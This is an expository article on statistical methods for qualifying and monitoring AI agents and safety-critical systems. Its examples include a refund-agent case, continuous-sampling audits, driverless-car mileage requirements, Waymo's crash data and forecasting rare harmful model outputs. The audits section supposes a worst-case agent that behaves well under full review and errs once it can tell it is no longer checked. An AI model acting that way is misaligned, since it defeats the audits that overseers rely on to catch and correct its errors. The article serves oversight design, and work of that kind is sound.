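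Cho and Sun also tried releasing answers that scored well several times in a row, without using any marked answers. With thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95, this released 77 to 87 percent of answers, of which 5.7 to 8.2 percent were wrong. Requiring repeated maximum scores kept errors within the limit but released at most 1.3 percent of answers. Cho and Sun therefore couldn't tell from the second model's scores alone which threshold was safe.

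Searching for a rule accounts for many of the marked answers. At most about one in eight concerned the maximum-score threshold, because far more answers passed the lower thresholds. A company that had chosen the maximum-score rule in advance could have tested it on 105 answers that scored the maximum, allowing two errors. Passing that test would show with 90 percent confidence that the rule's error rate is below 5 percent, and a rule with a 1.2 percent error rate would pass about 87 percent of the time. The experiment used a benchmark's answers, with corrections, in place of live experts, who may disagree or make mistakes.

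On 1,676 harder questions, the method approved no rule at a tolerated error rate of 5 percent, even with 800 marked answers. At 10 percent, it approved a rule in 22 of 30 repetitions. The maximum-score rule had an observed error rate of about 1.5 percent on these questions, so it was not approved at 5 percent because there was too little evidence.

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply their limit to the agent and its reviewers together. They tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, such as checking whether a patient's kidneys were injured after a scan. For each system, they chose a confidence threshold on 375 cases, then tested it unchanged on the other 375. A system qualified if the lower confidence bound on the combined success rate was at least 76 percent, assuming human reviewers get 90 percent of their cases right.

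Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate without help, at 72.5 and 72.8 percent. To meet the target, GPT-5.4 had to send more cases to human reviewers than Sonnet 5 did, 39.2 percent compared with 29.6 percent, because its stated confidence was a poorer guide to which of its answers were right. GLM-5.2 sent 10.9 percent and had an estimated success rate of 76.2 percent, just above the target. It failed because the lower bound on that rate, 72.5 percent, was below the target.

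The choice of limit matters for serious errors. Under the assumption about reviewers, Sonnet 5's results imply that about 16 percent of the cases it handled without review were wrong. Good reviewers can offset those errors in the average, but that doesn't help the patients whose cases were wrong. Cho and Sun instead limit the error rate among the unreviewed cases, which is closer to what the refund shop needs.

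Chatrath and colleagues assumed rather than measured the reviewers' 90 percent success rate. They calculate that it could fall to 68 percent for Sonnet 5 and 81 percent for GPT-5.4 before the system stopped qualifying. They also found that, across a range of targets, 46 percent of thresholds chosen to just meet the target on the first set of cases also met it on new cases. When they aimed five percentage points higher on the first set, 95 percent did.

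Lonkar's proposal is stricter, though it has no supporting data yet. The automated documents have to meet all of its separate error limits, and the available staff have to be able to handle the share sent for review. If no threshold meets all the conditions, the software doesn't qualify, and nobody may relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

### After an update or a fix

Jarmak points out that an agent's record describes only the combination of model version, instructions and surrounding software that produced it. Lonkar would start a new qualification after any change to the model, prompt, input processing or threshold. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly holds that observations that were valid when made may no longer apply after a change, so the operator has to judge them against the changed agent.

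Chatrath and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. If only the target or the cost of review changes, the operator can recalculate from the existing results. If the definition of success changes, the operator can rescore the saved runs, if they contain everything the new definition requires. If the agent, its tools or the kind of cases changes, the operator has to test the agent again. In the refund case, a new tolerated rate is a change of the first kind, a decision to count double payments as errors is the second, and a new model is the third.

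After an update, evidence from the old version can still help bound the new version's error rate. If both versions decide on the same new refunds, the new version can err only where the old one errs or where the two disagree. Its error rate is therefore at most the old error rate plus the rate of disagreement, and a computer can count disagreements without anyone checking the refunds. Suppose the old version had 300 clean refunds and the two versions then agreed on all of 3,000 others. The old error rate is then at most 1.23 percent and the disagreement rate at most 0.12 percent, each at 97.5 percent confidence. The new version's error rate is therefore at most 1.35 percent at 95 percent confidence, as long as the mix of refunds stays the same.

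A fix made after an error also creates a new version, and in that case it is reasonable to restart the count. The shop should rerun old refunds to check whether the fix broke anything else. The refund that prompted the fix no longer counts as a trial, because the developer designed the fix to handle it.

But every new version gets a new chance to pass by luck. *PACE* (2026) describes this problem in agents that rewrite their own instructions. The agent typically proposes a change, tests it on a small set of questions and keeps it if the score goes up. Because it reuses the same questions every round, it accumulates changes that only happened to suit them. *PACE* proposes a sequential test that remains valid for any number of looks at the data.

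*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) divides a single 5 percent risk among all the updates an agent ever proposes. In its example, the first update gets about 3 of the 5 percentage points, leaving about 2 for all later ones. The update has to improve the main result by a margin set in advance without making two protected results unacceptably worse. Failing either protected test blocks the update, however large the improvement.

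More simply, the shop could give the first version half of the 5 percent risk, the second version half of what remains, and so on. With one attempt per version and a tolerated rate of 10 percent, the first four versions would need 36, 42, 49 and 55 approvals in a row. Each fix adds only six or seven approvals to the requirement, and the chance of ever promoting a version whose error rate is at or above the tolerated rate stays below 5 percent.

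### Random audits after promotion

Harold Dodge proposed the reset rule for factories in 1943, but with a second step that Taneja and Weber's table lacks. As Hryniewicz describes the plan, inspectors check every item until a set number in a row have no defects. They then check only a random fraction, *f*, of the items. If they find a defect, they go back to checking everything. The formula that gives the 202 reviews also gives the average length of the first phase.

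Audits change what the rule can guarantee. Without them, the shop eventually promotes a bad agent and never finds out. With them, a bad agent keeps returning to full review, where the employee corrects its errors. If a share *p* of the agent's actions are wrong, the long-run share of all actions that go out wrong is

*p* × (1 − *f*)*q*^*N* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)*q*^*N*)

For a run of 29 and audits of 10 percent of actions, this share is at most 3.7 percent, whatever the agent's error rate. It peaks when the agent errs in about 7 percent of actions, because a better agent makes fewer errors and a worse one spends more time under full review.

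This limit assumes a constant error rate. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that Dodge's plan guarantees a different limit without that assumption. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, did the same for several variants. In the worst case, the agent makes no errors under full review and gets every action wrong once audits begin. If one action in ten is audited, nine errors get through on average before an audit catches the tenth. The agent then completes 29 clean actions under full review before audits resume, so 9 of every 39 actions, or 23 percent, are uncaught errors.

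| Share of actions audited | Highest share wrong, constant error rate | Highest share wrong, any behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.0% | 62% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 39% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 23% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 12% |

Hryniewicz reports that statisticians often criticise the second limit as unrealistic because it describes a process run by an "evil demon" who outwits the inspector. That scenario is more plausible for an AI agent, which may be able to tell from an approval step whether a person is checking its work. Both limits also assume that the checker notices every error and that the shop can reverse the ones it finds.

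The rule of three also shows how quickly audits reveal a change for the worse. If the error rate rises to *p*, an action leads to a noticed error with probability *fsp*, where *s* is the detection rate. The shop then has a 95 percent chance of noticing an error within about

3/(*fsp*)

actions. Suppose an update raises the refund agent's error rate to 10 percent, the shop audits 10 percent of refunds, and the employee notices 80 percent of errors. The shop should notice within about 375 refunds, or two days, by which time about 37 refunds may have gone wrong. If the error rate rises only to 1 percent, it can take 3,750 refunds, or nearly three weeks.

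Returning to full review after a single error may be more than a busy shop can manage. Dodge and Torrey later proposed a variant that continues auditing after the first error and returns to full review only if another error follows soon. This allows for an occasional slip but, as Hryniewicz notes, gives weaker protection against a sudden decline in quality. In another variant, an inspector who finds a defect also checks the unaudited items from the same batch. For the shop, this would mean reviewing the nine refunds the audit skipped. Other plans lower the audited fraction in steps while the record stays clean.

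Recent proposals for AI agents also make demotion easier than promotion. Weber and Taneja would return a skill to closer supervision automatically when its correction rate gets too high, and require a person's authorisation to promote it again. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, sets out five levels of autonomy. At the second-highest level, people audit samples of the agent's work, and at the highest, the agent merges and releases code within set rules. An agent automatically loses its level when a measure passes its limit in repeated tests or real use, for example after a model upgrade.

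Audits also let Taneja and Weber bound the agent's error rate without review, which they could not do from their count of approvals. The agent takes the audited actions on its own, and a random draw covers both easy and difficult cases. If the shop audits 20 of its 200 daily refunds, it collects 300 audited refunds in 15 days. If all of them are correct and the employee would have noticed any error, the upper bound on the error rate without review is 1 percent. The shop has to draw the sample after the agent has acted, so that neither the agent nor anyone who benefits from its record has advance information about which refunds the employee will check.

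## Errors too rare for testing alone

A shop can audit 300 refunds in 15 days, but it can't run enough tests to show that an agent will delete the customer database less than once in a billion actions. Under the rule of three, that would take three billion actions without a deletion. Engineers of aircraft and driverless cars have long faced requirements this strict, and the cars now have a large public record.

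### How many miles without a death

In 2013, Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher.

Their first calculation treats every mile as a trial and assumes that nobody dies. For a tolerated rate of 1.09 per 100 million and 95 percent confidence, the number of miles is

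ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million

The rule of three gives the same answer to three digits. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

A fleet can be safer than human drivers and still fail this test. If its death rate were 20 percent below the human rate, it would average 2.4 deaths in 275 million miles and have a 9 percent chance of having none. So Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its death rate when some deaths occur.

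If *x* people die, chance alone makes the count vary by about √*x*, and the usual 95 percent margin is 1.96 times that. As a share of the count, the margin is 1.96/√*x*. For a margin of 20 percent, we need

*x* = (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths

At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the fleet of 100 cars.

It takes longer still to show that a fleet is better than human drivers. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would average 124 deaths, and a fleet that was 20 percent safer would average 99. That gap is just wide enough to give the fleet an 80 percent chance of passing a test at 95 percent confidence. For an improvement of 5 percent, the distance is 215 billion miles. Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so they take fewer miles:

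| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles to show a rate no higher, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to measure that rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They considered even these distances optimistic, partly because the death rate from human driving keeps changing; in 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. The calculation also treats deaths as independent, although one crash can kill several people.

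### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The total three months earlier was just over 220 million, so the fleet probably passed RAND's 275 million in July. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas:

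| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row depends on very few crashes. Waymo reports a difference of 55 crashes, which implies about 58 for human drivers and three for its own cars. With three events the multiplier is 7.8, so the upper bound is 7.8/271.3, or 0.029 crashes per million miles. That is about a seventh of the human rate, so luck probably doesn't explain the difference.

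Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. At RAND's rate for human drivers, about three people would die in 271.3 million miles. Even if nobody had died in a crash with a Waymo car over that distance, the upper bound would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate. With one death, Waymo would need 435 million miles to reach the same bound, and with two, 578 million. The human rate is only a rough guide here, since it is a national figure that includes motorways and country roads.

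Waymo chose the benchmark itself, but it publishes the data, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The most debatable adjustment raises the human injury rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower. The mix of software versions in the record is a larger obstacle to bounding the current risk. Waymo pools them because the record of any single version would be much shorter.

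The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines*, in July 2026. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, since companies report scrapes that human drivers would ignore. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles.

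According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), that rate is 68 percent below the human one, and the rate of injury crashes is 81 percent lower. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, it was 4 percent higher.

Teoh and colleagues found no reports of fatal crashes in those years. By the rule of three, 50 million miles without one give an upper bound of 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, more than five times RAND's human death rate. The study therefore supports Waymo's claim about injuries but doesn't settle the question of deaths. It can't give a crash rate for other companies, because they have to report their crashes but not their miles.

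Nearly all of this evidence comes from after the cars went into service. Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By about then, its cars had driven some 20 million miles on public roads. Companies did most such testing with a trained driver ready to take over. Even if all 20 million miles had been driverless and free of deaths, the upper bound would have been 15 deaths per 100 million miles, fourteen times the human rate.

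Waymo therefore had to justify the release another way. It uses a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable, supported by evidence about its design and tests. Some of its evidence about deaths comes from simulations in which Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with the software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo uses its road record to check the safety case after release.

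### One failure in a billion hours

Software engineers had reached the same limit two decades before RAND did. Regulators required critical equipment on civil aircraft to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours of flight. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies about 100 million hours in 30 years, so even at that rate, one critical system has about a 10 percent chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in the fleet. Each aircraft has many such systems, so the total risk is higher.

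Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a period of failure-free running tells us about the next one. For an observer with no prior opinion of the failure rate, they derived the chance that software which has run for *t*₀ hours without failing will run for another *t* hours:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If *t* equals *t*₀, the chance is one half, so a system that has run for a thousand clean hours has an even chance of running cleanly for another thousand. For an even chance of a billion clean hours, it must first run cleanly for a billion hours.

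A strong prior opinion can shorten the test, but then most of the confidence comes from the opinion. Suppose an engineer wants an even chance of a million clean hours but can test for only a thousand. With the simplest form of prior, the engineer has to believe before testing that there is an even chance of 999,000 clean hours, and the test adds only the last 0.1 percent.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the testing time for a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails on average once in 10 billion hours, which is 1.14 million years for one copy or 114 years for 10,000 copies running side by side. By the rule of three, a clean test would have to run three times as long to demonstrate this rate.

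Running the tests faster than real time helps only when the system acts rarely. Butler and Finelli calculated the average testing time before the first failure if each test takes a tenth of a second:

| How often the system receives an input in use | Average testing time |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 32 years |
| Once a day | 1.3 years |
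| Once a month | 16 days |

A flight control system belongs in the top row. An emergency system that acts once a month could be tested if running each test and checking the answer took no more than a tenth of a second. Butler and Finelli considered tests that fast unlikely for most slow systems.

Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement can still take too long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to 0.08 percent as the developers removed six faults. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 fixes. But developers can fix a fault only after it appears, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

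Real software behaves much the same way. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Every fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one.

Another proposal was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each failed independently once in 10,000 inputs, two would fail together only about three times in 100 million. In experiments, though, the versions failed together much more often than independence would imply. Some inputs are hard for every team, so when one version gets an input wrong, the others are more likely to get it wrong too. For the same reason, a second AI model that checks the first may also fail on the cases the first gets wrong.

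Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on such extreme reliability. British guidelines for nuclear power allowed designers to assume no better than one failure in 10,000 demands from safety-critical software, so a plant that needed more protection had to have separate safety mechanisms. The shop could do the same by not giving the agent permission to delete the database, or by having the bank refuse any refund above $500. It would then only have to show that these simpler barriers work.

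In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini still stood by the basic argument. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the doubt then shifted to whether the simulator is realistic and whether the automatic checker recognises every failure. The limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can feasibly collect. Littlewood and Strigini denied having set a fixed limit, such as the one failure in 10,000 that others had attributed to them.

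### The worst prior that fits the evidence

If testing alone can't demonstrate the required rate, the rest of the confidence has to come from what people already know about the system. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, and when the record contains no failures, the prior's exact shape can determine the result. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support. The calculation then finds, among all the priors that fit those beliefs, the one that gives the least confidence in the system.

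*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to RAND's question. It assumes an assessor who is 90 percent confident that a driverless car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, which means at most 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. The only other constraint on the prior is the assessor's belief that no car can have a death rate below 1 in 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre or an engine can always fail.

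The least favourable prior is easy to find when nobody has died. The 90 percent should go where a clean record is least likely, which is at the highest rate that still counts as 100 times safer. The other 10 percent should go to cars that are unacceptable but hard to expose, with a death rate just above the human one. If *θ* is the initial confidence, *ε* the target rate and *p* the human rate, the probability after *n* clean miles that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is no lower than

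*θe*^(−*εn*) / (*θe*^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)*e*^(−*pn*))

To reach 95 percent, the odds in the car's favour have to be 19 to 1. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*) / (*p* − *ε*)

For *θ* = 0.9 the answer is 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. An assessor who starts with only 10 percent confidence needs 476 million. The same formula gives the distance for other starting points:

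| Initial confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |
| 95% or more | none |

An assessor who starts with 50 percent confidence needs almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles. One who starts with 95 percent needs no test, because that is already the required confidence.

The method is cautious in other ways. However many clean miles the car drives, the assessor can never conclude that it is more than 100 times safer than human drivers, because the initial beliefs assign no probability to any lower death rate. Deaths also count heavily against the car. Zhao and colleagues calculate that if there are 43 deaths during testing, showing that the car is 20 percent safer than human drivers would take 79 billion miles even with 90 percent initial confidence, compared with 5 billion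 in the corresponding classical calculation. A car that was 100 times safer would almost never have 43 deaths in 5 billion miles, so the deaths weaken the initial belief that was supposed to shorten the test.

Zhao and colleagues extend the method to software updates. If the old version has driven 69 million clean miles and the assessor is certain that the new one is no worse, the new version needs no miles of its own. If the assessor is only 99 percent confident, the new version needs 19 million miles, and at 80 percent confidence it needs 170 million. The same calculation applies to a move to a new city.

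The 90 percent initial confidence needs justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest building the car with a simple safety system, separate from the machine learning, that can stop it. Engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods. The initial confidence would then come from how many similar systems that passed the same verification turned out to be free of dangerous faults.

Littlewood and Strigini had already shown how much experience that takes. By Laplace's rule of succession, a development method needs eight successes out of eight before the chance of success on the next project reaches 90 percent. For a driverless car, a success would be an earlier model proven to be 100 times safer than human drivers. By the rule of three, that proof would take about 27.5 billion clean miles for each model, and nobody has it for even one. A claim about a small emergency-stop system, which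 engineers have built and used many times, has a better chance of meeting this standard than a claim about the whole car.

### Releasing in stages

Since the strongest evidence comes from operation, a cautious developer can let the system operate a little, and then more if nothing goes wrong. Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini made this approach quantitative. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes their method as "confidence bootstrapping". After each clean period, conservative Bayesian inference gives a lower limit on the chance that the next period will also be clean, and that limit determines how long the next period may be.

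The developer needs confidence only in the next stage, which is a more modest goal than proving a tiny failure rate for all time. A failure rate far too high for a fleet of a million cars may be very unlikely to cause a death in the first 100,000 miles.

A simple version shows how the calculation works. Suppose the shop believes with probability *θ* that its agent has no fault that could ever make it delete the database. If there is such a fault, it strikes with an unknown probability *q* on each action. After *n* clean actions, the chance that the next *m* are clean is

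(*θ* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*)^(*n*+*m*)) / (*θ* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*)^*n*)

The shop doesn't know *q*, so it uses the value that makes this chance lowest. A fault that strikes often would probably have shown itself already, and one that strikes very rarely will probably stay hidden during the next stage too. The worst fault is in between. For *θ* = 0.9 and a next stage as long as the record so far, it is a fault with about a 50 percent chance of having appeared by now. The table gives the worst-case chance of a deletion in the next stage:

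| Length of the next stage | *θ* = 50% | *θ* = 90% | *θ* = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the clean record so far | 2.6% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Half | 11% | 1.6% | 0.15% |
| Equal | 17% | 2.6% | 0.25% |
| Twice | 25% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Ten times | 40% | 7.3% | 0.7% |

For a given starting confidence, the limit on the next stage's risk depends only on the ratio of that stage's length to the clean record. A shop that starts out 90 percent confident that the agent will never delete the database, and doubles the agent's total number of actions at each stage, faces at most a 2.6 percent chance of a deletion per stage. This holds whether the total goes from 1,000 actions to 2,000 or from a million to two million. Across all stages, the chance that the agent ever deletes the database can't exceed 10 percent.

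With the ordinary rule, the shop needed about 58,400 clean actions before it could conclude that the chance of such an error in the next 1,000 actions was at most 5 percent. Here it needs about 330. The difference comes entirely from the 90 percent figure, so the shop needs good evidence for it, such as a test showing that the database rejects deletion commands from the agent's account.

There is no clean record before the first stage, so the worst-case chance of a failure equals the initial doubt. The shop should therefore begin where a failure does little harm, for example with a copy of the database. A new stage may also bring new conditions. Waymo added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and clean miles in Phoenix are weaker evidence about either city than about Phoenix. The calculation supports a longer stage of the same work, but a new kind of work needs a fresh start or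 an argument that it is no more dangerous.

### Forecasts from near misses

Developers can also study events that are more common than the error they fear. Waymo's comparison of injury crashes does this to some extent, since a car that rarely injures people probably rarely kills them. But such events can mislead. Test drivers take control of a driverless car when they think it is about to make a mistake, and companies have counted these takeovers for years. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) warns against treating fewer takeovers as proof of greater safety. As a car improves, its driver may trust it more, pay less attention, and so fail to take over when needed.

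Language models allow a more direct measurement because they assign a probability to each possible continuation of a text. A developer can use these probabilities to calculate how likely a model is to give a particular harmful answer to a prompt, even if it never gives that answer in the test. If the harmful answer could take many forms, the developer can estimate its probability by running the prompt many times. The probabilities distinguish a prompt with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer from one with no chance, whereas a pass-or-fail test records both as clean.

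*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses these probabilities to predict what will happen when a model receives far more prompts than its developer can test. The method gives each prompt a score of

−ln(−ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability of the harmful behaviour. Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The developer fits a line to the highest scores in the test and extends it. To forecast the riskiest of a million prompts, for example, the developer finds the score that only one prompt in a million would exceed.

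Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The riskiest has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the tenth riskiest has a 1 in 10⁹ chance. From the tenth prompt to the first, the share of prompts at least that risky falls tenfold, and the exponent falls from 9 to 6, a factor of 1.5. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold step divides the exponent by 1.5 again. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts would then have a 1 in 10⁴ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of a million would have about a 1 in 60 chance.

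Running each of the 1,000 test prompts once would give a clean record at least 99.9 percent of the time, and that record would put an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the average rate of harmful answers. The bound would be correct, but one of the next million prompts could still produce a harmful answer about once in every 60 attempts.

The forecast is sensitive to the slope of the line. In the same example, the result for larger numbers of prompts changes considerably with the probability for the tenth-riskiest prompt:

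| Number of prompts | Riskiest prompt, if the tenth in the test is 1 in 100 million | If it is 1 in a billion | If it is 1 in 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 460 | 1 in 145 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 20 |

A real test would use more than two prompts to fit the line, which would reduce this uncertainty but not remove it. The paper reports successful forecasts of several kinds of behaviour, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and attempts to gain power, for up to a thousand times as many prompts as the test used. A service that handles billions of requests would therefore need a test of millions of prompts to stay within that range.

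The method also assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the ones users will send. If attackers invent a new trick after release, their prompts may have much higher probabilities than any on the line. Butler and Finelli's extrapolation had a similar weakness, since a steady trend over six faults did not guarantee that the 23rd would follow it.

Agents that carry out long tasks are harder to forecast than models that answer a single prompt. Whether an agent deletes a database may depend on dozens of steps and on what other programs return, so there is often no single answer whose probability the developer can measure directly. In that case, the developer has to run the task repeatedly and count the deletions. It takes about three million runs without a deletion to show that the chance of one on that task is below one in a million.
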